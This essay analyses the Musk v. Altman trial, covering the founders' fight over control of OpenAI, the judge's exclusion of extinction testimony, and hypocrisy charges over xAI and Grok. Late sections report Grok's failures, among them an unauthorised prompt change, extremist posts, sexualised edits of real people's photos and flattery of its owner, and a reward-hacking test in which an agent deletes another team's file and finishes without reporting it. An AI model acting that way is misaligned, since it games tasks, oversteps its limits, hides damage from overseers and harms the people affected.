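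In this email, Brockman and Sutskever said they feared Musk would keep control as AGI came closer "despite current intent to the contrary". That wording grants that he might sincerely mean to give it up, though people often quote the email as an accusation that he wanted to be a dictator. Musk had told them that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They answered that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI, so a threat to resign would count for little. Musk was afraid that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Brockman and Sutskever shared that fear, but thought it foolish to respond with a structure in which Musk could become a dictator "if you chose to".

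This is a good argument about institutions, but it is poor evidence of Musk's motives because it would work just as well if they were excellent.

In the email, Brockman and Sutskever also told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgment fully because they didn't understand what he was after. They asked why the chief executive's title mattered so much to him and why his reasons for wanting it had changed. They also asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it was connected to his political goals. But they credited him with having "stood his ground" over who would control AGI in the long run, when they had been ready to ignore the question.

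Musk replied nine minutes after they sent it. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote, and told them either to go off on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was a "fool" giving them free money to create a startup. He then added that he was not pressing them to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

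Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk called the episode the "final straw" on the stand. He said the others had gone back on what they had agreed and really wanted a for-profit company in which they owned as much as possible. He has a point about the reversal. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in an email that they had nearly agreed, and that thoughts of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from raising the issue of control. But in the same email they offered to give up their equity and make themselves "easily firable" to keep working with him, which suggests they cared about more than their shares.

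Musk had begun to hold back money before the email. In late August, during the talks, Birchall told him that he was withholding the usual quarterly donation of $5 million and asked whether to keep doing so. Musk said yes. According to OpenAI, another donor, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and running costs in the meantime. Musk may have been reluctant to finance an organisation whose future was unclear, or he may have been applying pressure.

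According to OpenAI, Zilis relayed Musk's conditions for a lasting return to the nonprofit in early October. He wanted two more seats on its board and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a time and not to recruit its staff if they left. They never agreed. If OpenAI's account is right, Musk wanted more power over the charity as well as the company.

### The Tesla proposal

By OpenAI's account, Musk began trying in the autumn of 2017 to persuade the others that OpenAI could fulfil its mission only by merging into Tesla. Brockman's notes show that by early November the others were already discussing what to do if Musk pursued AGI there. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote to them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI's timeline reports him as saying that it would fail unless it merged into Tesla, but his email that day described two possible paths,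 a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and said that both might happen together.

Musk sent the exchange to Andrej Karpathy, a researcher he had hired away from OpenAI the previous June, and Karpathy set out how a merger might work. OpenAI would attach itself to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla build a fully self-driving car within two or three years, sales would rise sharply, and the income would pay for AI research on Google's scale. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever with his approval. He wrote that Tesla was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the odds were small.

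The others refused. OpenAI says its staff didn't want to work at Tesla, but Brockman and Sutskever had also raised a more principled objection in their September email, when the founders were considering buying a chip company through Tesla. They pointed out that Tesla has a duty to maximize returns for its shareholders, and that OpenAI's mission was different. Musk was now proposing to put all of OpenAI under that duty, which fits poorly with his later lawsuit, in which he accused OpenAI of putting profit ahead of charity.

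Musk's conduct in the negotiations is easier to reconcile with a main aim of stopping Google. In November 2018, when he had left the board and had no reason to build a legal case, Musk told the video-game executive Gabe Newell that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind. He said he had decided to try to provide one through Tesla, which had billions of dollars a year to spend on hardware and at least "a dark horse chance to keep Google honest". That December he wrote to OpenAI's leaders that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of Hassabis.

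Musk pursued this aim in a way that was hard on OpenAI. As he was leaving in February 2018, Zilis asked him by text whether she should stay close to the organisation "to keep info flowing". He told her to stay "close and friendly", and said he would try to move three or four of its people to Tesla. He also thought OpenAI was unlikely to become a serious force if he concentrated on Tesla's AI. He may have believed that one strong rival to Google was better than two weak ones, but he had again chosen the organisation that he ran.

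### Control as a means and as an end

The first premise of the control interpretation is therefore sound. Musk wanted most of the shares, a majority of the board and the chief executive's job at the start, and he told the jury that he had wanted the first two. When he couldn't get this control, he moved his efforts to a company he already ran.

Musk's reason for wanting control is less clear. He testified that he needed to make sure OpenAI went "in the right direction" and that he was putting up most of the capital. Both are ordinary reasons, and a little evidence from the time supports the first. In August 2017 Zilis told Birchall that Musk wanted control "to prevent this from going squirrely", but "squirrely" could describe a reckless AI project, an unreliable management team or a bad investment.

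Musk's published emails from 2017 and 2018 contain much more about speed, talent and money than about how to make an AI system safe. That may reflect his priorities, or only that he was writing to people who already shared his worries. In January 2018 Brockman promised him that OpenAI would put increasing effort into safety, unlike the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions. Musk had evidently complained to him about safety work done for show, so it would be wrong to conclude that safety didn't interest him.

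Brockman wondered how deep Musk's concern about AGI went. After a conversation with Zilis in November 2017, he noted in his diary that Musk wasn't going to put his personal money on the line. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wrote, "then why not?" The question is fair, but Musk's unwillingness is weak evidence of how concerned he was. He had already given more than anyone else, and he might have doubted that this team deserved a fortune.

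Musk could have made the same demands out of fear of AGI, to protect a large investment, or simply because he wanted power, so the limits he would accept on his control are better evidence of his aims. He offered a board that could eventually outvote him, which someone seeking absolute control would have little reason to do. But he resisted a guarantee that the board would ever gain that power, which a founder worried only about safety could have welcomed.

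Altman's story that Musk spoke of passing control to his children, if true, would make a wish for personal power the more likely explanation. But it has little independent support. OpenAI had already published the allegation in January 2026, but OpenAI is on Altman's side of the case, and Brockman and Sutskever didn't mention heirs when they listed their worries in September 2017. Some reports also state the allegation more firmly than Altman did. Axios wrote that Musk wanted control to pass to his children, whereas Altman quoted him as saying only that "maybe" it should.

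### What the other founders wanted

The email of 20 September questioned Altman's motives too, though it is usually read as a case against Musk. Both men wanted to be chief executive, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, and Altman got the job. He has said that AGI should not be under any one person's control, and the email confirms that he argued for this at the time. The principle also suited his interests, since he was Musk's main competitor for the post. Altman may still have been sincere, just as Musk may have sincerely feared Google while demanding a majority. But Altman's opposition to Musk is weak evidence of how he would have used the same power.

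Altman was enthusiastic about the nonprofit but open to another structure. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting on 6 November 2017, Altman told him and Sutskever that if they weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public mission. Altman also wanted Musk to stay on the board and hoped to avoid a war with him.

Brockman's private notes are the most revealing evidence. In September 2017 he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) called the notes the most damaging evidence for Musk's claim that the others had lied to him. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer Molo pressed Brockman about the billion dollars at trial, after Brockman disclosed that his stake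 was now worth almost $30 billion. Brockman plainly thought about getting rich, but many people who do also believe in what they are building.

Brockman's diary entries from that November are more serious because they bear on honesty. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, since "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that, in the ruling that sent the case to trial, the judge cited the note about lying alongside an email in which Zilis had told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit.

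OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts, which partly support its position. Brockman was deciding whether to make the commitment Musk demanded, and he was warning himself against a promise he might break. OpenAI says he never made that promise. The remark about stealing is a moral objection to a plan, and Brockman seems to have acted on that objection to some extent. According to *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, he testified that he, Sutskever and Altman considered voting Musk off the board, but that he and Sutskever decided it felt "wrong".

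The longer extracts that OpenAI published also include lines that reflect badly on it. "The true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote. He predicted that if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit company, Musk would "correctly" say that they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting to do it, "just without him". OpenAI maintains that Musk and his staff knew what Brockman and Sutskever preferred. They may have known that the two men wanted a for-profit company, but it is harder to believe they knew that the two wanted it without Musk.

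Brockman testified that nobody should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI", and he had told Musk the same in 2017. He also had a personal interest in this principle. In the September entry about escaping from Musk, he complained that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

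## The judge's remark about Musk and the future of humanity

On the morning of 30 April 2026, before the jury came in, Judge Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers during an argument about a slide that she suspected plenty of people didn't want to put the future of humanity in his hands. She immediately added that it didn't matter. Several commentators quoted the first remark as a rebuke, and on its own it seems to support the control interpretation.

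### The ruling in March

The slide was for Stuart Russell, Musk's expert witness on AI. OpenAI had asked the judge to exclude him altogether. Its lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist" in the motion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*.

At a hearing on 13 March the judge indicated that she would probably let Russell testify, so OpenAI's lawyer asked her at least to bar him from giving his view that AGI could threaten humanity's existence. According to Local News Matters, the lawyer said Russell put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, which would compound to roughly 10 to 26 percent. The lawyer argued that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that they were citing industry leaders' estimates only to show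 that the risk existed.

Gonzalez Rogers decided the matter on 25 March, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Russell had summarised his evidence as four opinions, and she allowed three of them:

| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Allowed |
| Without more work on understanding and controlling it, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Allowed |
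| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Allowed |
| If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic | Excluded |

OpenAI had attacked the third opinion as "nothing more than Russell's say-so". The judge pointed to Russell's decades in the field and to the heavy private investment in AI that he had cited as evidence.

She gave two reasons for excluding the fourth. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, and Musk's side had confirmed that Russell didn't adopt them. An expert may not simply pass on what others have said out of court, because the opposing lawyers can't cross-examine those people. She also applied Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its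 value as proof.

Her ruling was open to dispute because she had excluded the whole opinion, although both reasons concerned the probabilities and Russell's one-sentence summary of the opinion contained no numbers.

### The exchange of 30 April

Musk had testified the day before that "the biggest risk is that AI kills us all". The Information, whose reporter was in the courtroom, wrote that this displeased the judge and that she told the lawyers the next morning, "Issues of extinction are excluded."

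Russell was due to testify that Thursday, and Molo had prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. OpenAI objected. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo said the judge had barred only numerical estimates of the likelihood of extinction, not references to the risk. The judge disagreed and said Russell could not discuss anything about a catastrophe or extinction.

Molo raised his voice and said it was ironic that OpenAI "says they are about AI safety" but was trying to stop the jury from hearing about this risk. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) gives the longest account of what followed. The judge told Molo that Russell could testify to the risks she had found credible. When Molo insisted that the extinction risk was real, she said she believed that he might believe it. He answered that he more than believed it, since many experts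 around the world agreed, and said, "This is a real risk, we all could die."

Gonzalez Rogers replied that it was "also ironic" that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite these risks. She then made the remark about humanity's future and added, "But it doesn't matter, we aren't going to get into those issues." She accepted that AI had risks and that safety was an issue, "but there are boundaries". She didn't want anyone exploiting the subject in her courtroom "for the world to see".

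Molo had just accused OpenAI of irony, and with the word "also" the judge turned the accusation back on his client. Several reports leave the word out, which makes it look as if she had brought up Musk's inconsistency unprompted.

Molo's complaint had some force. Altman's lawyers were dismissing as alarmist a fear that Altman had publicly endorsed. In 2023 he and Russell both signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Midas Project, a civil society group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed this out when OpenAI filed its motion against Russell. Musk's lawyers were pressing the same fear, though it hadn't kept Musk from building the technology himself.

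### What exactly did she say?

The reports agree on the substance of the judge's remark but differ on whether it referred to "plenty of people" or "some people". Morrow's *A subplot of the Musk-Altman trial*, a commentary for CNN, quotes "plenty of people", as do NTD and The Information. TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* and The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* quote "some people". Fortune (2026) and Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits* begin the quotation later and include neither phrase.

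| How the remark begins | Where |
|---|---|
| "I suspect" there are "plenty of people" who don't want to | NTD, The Information, Morrow |
| "There are some people who do not want to" | TechRadar, The A.V. Club |
| People "don't want to" | Fortune, Daily Sabah |

The last version turns a guess about some people into a statement about people in general. The first is probably closest to what she said, because it comes from a reporter who was in the room and because a phrase like "I suspect" is easily lost when someone shortens a quotation. None of these accounts quotes an official transcript, which would settle the matter. The public could not listen remotely either, because the live audio stream began only on 4 May, according to *Musk v. Altman trial*, a notice about remote access from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

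NTD's account is full, but it gets the judge's surname wrong and quotes her as saying that Musk was "eviscerating" a company in the field. Other reports have "creating", which makes far more sense.

### Why she kept extinction out

The charitable trust claim depended on what Musk's gifts had bound OpenAI to do and whether it had complied, not on how dangerous AI is. A company that broke a promise to a donor to remain a charity would be in the wrong even if AI turned out to be harmless, and even the certainty that AI would kill everyone would not put a company in breach of a trust if it had made no such promise.

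Safety was part of the purpose that Musk claimed for his gifts, though, so the jurors needed some idea of what the founders had feared. Gonzalez Rogers accepted this in March, when she wrote that Russell's opinions on AI's power and risks were "directly related to Musk's theory of the case", even though he offered none on OpenAI's own safety practices. But jurors could understand why someone might found a cautious charity without hearing an expert discuss human extinction. That testimony would have added little to the proof, and it might have led them to punish OpenAI for building AI at all.

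Her March order also contains an earlier version of the "ironic" remark. She wrote that Russell's testimony was not unfairly prejudicial when Musk had "independently pursued his own for-profit AI company". Presumably she meant that evidence about the whole industry's risks would reflect on xAI as much as on OpenAI. This observation helped Musk keep most of his expert's evidence, and commentators later used it against him.

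The order suggests that the judge was worried about distraction in general, not AI safety in particular. She refused to allow a "mini-trial" on OpenAI's negotiations with the two attorneys general, a law firm's investigation of Altman's 2023 dismissal, xAI's articles of incorporation, or an expert witness's family litigation. Human extinction from AI could also have taken up days of argument without helping the jury decide who had promised what.

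### What the jury could still hear

Some reports made the ban sound wider than it was. Fortune wrote that the judge had told the parties not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity during the trial. Taken literally, that would have barred much of the testimony she had already approved. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) reported that Russell, Musk's only expert on AI technology, testified on Monday 4 May about safety and the competition to build AGI.

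The judge also allowed evidence about how the companies behaved. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo asked Schizer, the expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review. The judge had ruled that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, could answer questions about an article she had co-written on AI regulation. Allowing such evidence also helped OpenAI, since Musk lost a fight to keep xAI's safety record out of the case, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

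The limits could also change. If one side "opened the door" by raising an excluded subject, the other could ask the judge to reconsider, as long as it did so away from the jury.

The jurors had already heard Musk say that AI might kill everyone. When he brought up the *Terminator* films in front of them, the judge cut the subject short by saying, "They got it, that's enough." Molo had made his plea earlier that day, before the jurors came in, and it was about an expert's slide. The A.V. Club describes the argument with Molo after the *Terminator* exchange, as if he had been defending his client's film references.

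### Her comments on Musk's unpopularity

Three days before the exchange, during jury selection, Gonzalez Rogers had been blunter about Musk's unpopularity. "There are a lot of people out there who don't like your client," she told his lawyer, The Mendocino Voice reported. The lawyer wanted her to dismiss several prospective jurors for bias and read out insults from their questionnaires, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge seats jury in Musk-OpenAI trial after bias challenges*. One prospective juror had called Musk a "world-class jerk", and another had called him greedy and racist.

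The judge turned down most of the challenges to jurors. She said that people who disliked Musk could still have "integrity for the judicial process", so dislike alone was no reason to dismiss a juror. This was also practical, because the court had to find nine jurors among 40 residents of the Bay Area, where hardly anyone could have lacked an opinion of Musk.

In March she had been less sure that his unpopularity would matter. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Case Will Test Jury Process for Rich and Famous* quotes her saying that the two sides might be "all equally liked" or "all equally disliked", and that she didn't know whether this "cuts one way or the other". By the end of jury selection she had heard a lot about what people thought of Musk, which may be why she was willing to say on 30 April what she suspected about public opinion.

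But the questionnaires are weak evidence for that suspicion. Forty people from one region don't represent the country, and someone can think a man is a jerk without having a view on whether he should run an AI company. The judge gave no sign of trying to measure anything, and in both conversations she mentioned Musk's unpopularity to set it aside.

### What commentators made of it

TechRadar called Gonzalez Rogers's reply to Molo "withering". The A.V. Club presented it as impatience with a lawsuit meant to "legally cripple" xAI's biggest competitor. Morrow thought the judge was pointing out Musk's "obvious philosophical contradictions". These readings have some basis, since she plainly saw a tension between Musk's warnings and his business, and said so with some irritation.

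When she made the remark, the judge was deciding what an expert could tell the jury, so she had no need to decide why Musk had sued or whether he was fit to control AGI. She did not find that his warnings were insincere or say that she herself distrusted him. The verdict she adopted at the end of the trial was about timing, and she did not find his warnings insincere then either.

Musk's motives were a legitimate subject at the trial. In her March order, Gonzalez Rogers had called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant", because his credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue". This supports the control interpretation better than her widely quoted remark does, since it shows that she thought a reasonable juror might believe Musk's interests as a competitor motivated the suit. But allowing jurors to hear evidence of that motive doesn't mean she concluded it was real.

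The irony the judge noticed doesn't prove that Musk is insincere either, because founding xAI is compatible with a real fear of AI as well as with a wish to win. Altman signed the statement on extinction while running OpenAI, so if the irony discredits Musk's concern for safety, it also discredits Altman's.

The ruling doesn't show that Musk had no safety concerns, especially since his side wanted the jury to hear about extinction and OpenAI tried to keep it out. But both a donor who sincerely feared AI and a cynical competitor would have wanted Russell to speak freely, since the competitor could expect frightened jurors to be harder on OpenAI. The fight over the slide is therefore very weak evidence of Musk's motives. OpenAI's objection is equally weak evidence of whether the company cares about safety, because lawyers usually try to exclude testimony that could hurt their client.

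Musk's supporters could also misuse the remark as proof that the judge was against him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that after the verdict Musk accused her of using the jury "as a fig leaf". The comment was sharp, and she could have ruled on the slide without it. But her pretrial rulings show little sign of hostility. She let in most of Russell's testimony over OpenAI's objections, refused to exclude Wazzan's estimate of what OpenAI and Microsoft had gained, and barred the defendants from asking Musk about ketamine.

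She also said there could be a trial "one day in a federal court" about whether AI had damaged humanity. She was distinguishing that case from Musk's, not predicting who would win it. If someone sued over an injury caused by an AI system, the plaintiff would have to prove the system's dangers as part of the case, and an expert like Russell might be the most important witness. Even then, extinction would be an awkward subject for a court, since most lawsuits are about harm that has already happened.

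## The charge of hypocrisy over xAI and Grok

The judge called it "ironic" that Musk was building AI himself, a point OpenAI's lawyers had been making for two days. In their opening statement on 28 April, they called his case "a pageant of hypocrisy", according to The Ringer (2026). Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer Savitt told the jurors to expect "a tale of two Elons", and that Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, said Musk had changed his position on OpenAI's nonprofit status. ARY News' *Elon Musk wanted 'keys to kingdom,' OpenAI lawyer says at trial* quotes Savitt on Musk's motive: "What he cares about is Elon Musk being on top."

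Commentators took up the charge while Musk was still testifying. Axios wrote that he portrayed himself as a leading advocate of AI safety, and that Savitt's questions implied his worries grew sharper "whenever someone else had the wheel". In *Musk Says He's Saving Humanity as He Battles Altman in Court* (2026), the Sydney Morning Herald business columnist Elizabeth Knight suggested that his record on AI safety was open to dispute and concluded that the fight was about money and control of a lucrative industry. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, in Oligarch Watch, a newsletter associated with the journalist Judd Legum, was harsher and accused Musk of a "loose relationship with the truth".

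These critics made three different complaints, some much stronger than others. Musk condemns AI built for profit but runs a for-profit laboratory. He warns that AI is dangerous, yet his own chatbot has repeatedly misbehaved. He also accuses OpenAI's leaders of taking what wasn't theirs, though xAI has trained its models partly on the output of OpenAI's models.

### A for-profit laboratory

Musk accused OpenAI of breaking a promise, but he also argued to the jury, by Axios' account, that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He said the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, and Fortune reported that he said the same of Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X. He avoided saying much more about xAI because SpaceX, which had bought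 it in February, was preparing to go public, and securities rules limit what executives may say at such a time.

Running an ordinary business is consistent with objecting to the conversion of a charity into one. "It's not OK to steal a charity," Musk said on his first day of testimony, and nobody gave money to xAI believing it was a charity. The legal claim required only the objection to the conversion.

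His claim about safety is harder to defend. When Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety protocols, Musk answered that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe. By that rule xAI can't be safe either, whatever precautions it takes. He could say instead that profit only makes safety harder, but then he would have needed to know something about OpenAI's precautions before condemning them. When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" xAI publishes such documents too and calls them model cards, although it released Grok 4 in July 2025 and didn't publish its card until August.

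xAI did once have a partial answer to the complaint about profit. Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, reported that it had organised itself as a for-profit benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder added that Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's compliance every year, and xAI to publish a report on its public impact.

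xAI then gave up this status without announcing it. According to Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status*, a page from an investment research firm, the company had the status from its launch in March 2023, and Nevada records show that it was gone by 9 May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which draws on an investigation by CNBC, reports that xAI had failed to deliver the annual reports. Musk's own lawyer Marc Toberoff apparently didn't know about the change, since he was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in May 2025.

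The dates are awkward for Musk. He first sued OpenAI for abandoning its public mission in February 2024. By early May, three months before he filed the federal suit, his own company xAI had dropped its status as a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's business adopted that legal form in October 2025, before the trial.

The importance of xAI dropping its benefit status is easy to overstate. Benefit status doesn't turn a company into a nonprofit, and xAI could have been careful without it. Sacra calls it one of the few formal legal checks on a company built for speed, but xAI had ignored it from the start, so it can't have slowed the company much. CNBC noted that a month after the change xAI began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that xAI dropped the status in order to use them. Gonzalez Rogers had refused to hold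 a "mini-trial" on xAI's articles of incorporation, so the episode has mattered more to commentators than it did to the jury.

Two other complaints about Musk concern charity more than AI. Musk testified that if looting a charity became acceptable, "the entire foundation of charitable giving in America will be destroyed". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, pointed out that Musk's own foundation had failed four years in a row to give away the 5% of its assets that the law requires. The second complaint comes from OpenAI, which says that in early 2017 Musk asked it to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driving software. Sutskever, Brockman, Karpathy and another researcher, Scott Gray, spent significant time on it, and Tesla then hired Karpathy.

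The Autopilot story comes from OpenAI, Musk's opponent in court. If it is accurate, a charity's staff worked for a company Musk ran, which is the closest parallel to what he accused the others of doing. The scale was tiny compared with a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but Musk objected to the principle as well as the sum.

### Grok's failures

Fortune (2023) reported that Musk introduced Grok in November 2023 as a chatbot that was "based & loves sarcasm". "Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who minds. Some of Grok's later problems came from this design, but the most serious incidents went well beyond rudeness.

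On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions on X. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) without authorisation, instructing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish the prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

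Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts, and on 12 July it apologised for the "horrific behavior". It blamed an update to the software around the model, which had made Grok prone for 16 hours to echo X users' posts, including extremist ones. Musk said Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the Hitler posts.

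In late December 2025 users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people, mostly women but sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or nearly undressed. X limited image generation to paying customers on 9 January 2026. Five days later it said Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations that month. The Sydney Morning Herald reported that the city of Baltimore later sued xAI, alleging that Grok had generated non-consensual sexual images and child pornography.

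By the end of Musk's second day on the stand, none of this had come up directly. Axios suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft might be holding it back, or avoiding it because the law on what chatbots do is so unsettled. Savitt suggested, though, that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist material. Musk replied that reading such things "doesn't mean you'll become racist or sexist". This is reasonable as a general point about training data, since developers routinely train models on offensive text and then teach them not to imitate it. But Grok did imitate such text in July 2025, and xAI said the cause was text that Grok was reading.

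These incidents may not show whether Musk fears AI, because someone can be terrified of human extinction and care little about an offensive chatbot. Musk has long objected to content moderation, so he may disagree with his critics about which speech is harmful, but that defence doesn't cover sexual images of real people made without their consent.

It also doesn't cover how the failures happened. In May 2025 one person could rewrite the instructions of a chatbot with millions of readers, and in July a faulty update changed its behaviour for most of a day. In both cases xAI failed to keep its system under control. A founder who believed that losing control of AI could kill everyone should have cared about these failures even if he didn't mind what Grok said. xAI's promises in May were sensible, but the July incident suggests that they were either late or insufficient.

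Grok has also favoured its owner. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, lists among Grok's faults that it would "praise and prioritize its creator to a suspicious degree". A chatbot that flatters Musk is mostly a joke at today's level of ability, but the same bias in a much more capable system would be an example of AI serving one man's interests, the danger Musk said he founded OpenAI to prevent.

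### Training on OpenAI's models

On 30 April one of OpenAI's lawyers asked Musk whether xAI had ever "distilled" technology from OpenAI. A developer distils a model by sending it many questions, collecting the answers and training another model to imitate them. This is usually much cheaper than working out independently how to produce answers as good.

TechRound, citing *The New York Times*, quotes Musk as replying, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies." Asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology to train its own models, he said it "partly" had. Reuters quotes him as adding later that it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI". This claim is milder because a company can check its model's answers against a rival's without training on the rival's answers.

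Musk may also have been wrong about the rest of the industry. Ostrovsky (2026), in *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles*, wrote that Chinese companies have been accused of distilling American models, but there was no sign of other leading Western laboratories doing it. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Ostrovsky that it would be "pretty surprising" if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind trained on competitors' outputs.

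The admission embarrassed Musk, but it is fairly weak support for a charge of hypocrisy. He had accused the defendants of misusing a charity's money, and copying a competitor's answers is a different kind of wrong, if it is wrong at all. He could even argue that OpenAI had promised to share its research, so xAI was only taking what should have been public. xAI's separate lawsuit accusing OpenAI of taking its trade secrets is more awkward for him. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because trade secrets are confidential and a chatbot's answers are not, but a company that learns from a rival's work without asking has less reason to be indignant when it suspects the rival of doing the same.

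"Partly" is also vague, since Musk didn't say how much of the training data came from OpenAI or what difference it made to Grok.

### How often Grok cheats

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, launched a public record of its safety tests on 1 December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) appears to succeed without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

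| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal adds that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Since every scenario has equal weight, a scenario in which the model always cheats adds four percentage points to its score. Grok's 50.9% could therefore mean it cheated every time in about half the scenarios, or about half the time in all of them.

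The figures can't be percentages of scenarios, as Faisal describes them, because 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of a scenario. He also reports wide margins of error, such as a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for another Anthropic model that scored 4.1%. An error several times that size still wouldn't close the 50-point gap between Grok and OpenAI's best model. Grok came second to last among the 20 models, behind even the four open-weight models (those that anyone can download), which scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

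Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in the industry. It says it pays for the public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest.

The result is bad for xAI on the kind of safety that Musk talks about most, since an agent that crosses boundaries to reach its goal is a small version of a system out of control. It is much less informative about Musk's sincerity. Google's two models in the table scored 8.0% and 62.8%, a gap that can't sensibly be attributed to Google caring about safety in only one of them. Speed, cost and technical skill affect such a score as well as a developer's priorities. OpenAI's low score also comes from a model released six months after the trial, following a summer in which other OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. Gray Swan's test therefore can't show which laboratory was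 more careful when Musk sued in 2024.

### What hypocrisy can prove

Answering an accusation by pointing out that the accuser does the same thing is what philosophers call the *tu quoque* ("you too") fallacy. A landlord who cheats his tenants may still be telling the truth when he testifies that another landlord cheats. Likewise, if Altman and Brockman misused charitable gifts, they did so regardless of whether Grok is safe or who owns xAI. Some of the best evidence for Musk's side was in Brockman's diary, which people can judge without trusting Musk.

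Savitt mostly avoided this fallacy. Axios observed that he didn't attack Musk's warnings about AGI. He argued instead that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from AGI as the people at OpenAI were. Evidence of inconsistent behaviour can support that argument because it is about motive.

The strength of this evidence depends on how differently Musk would have acted if fear of AI, rather than rivalry with Altman, had driven the lawsuit. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two motives are equally likely. If a man driven by rivalry would certainly run a for-profit laboratory, and a man driven by fear would do so half the time, learning about xAI should raise this person's estimate for rivalry from 50% to 67%. If a careless safety record is also twice as likely for the rival, the estimate rises to 80%.

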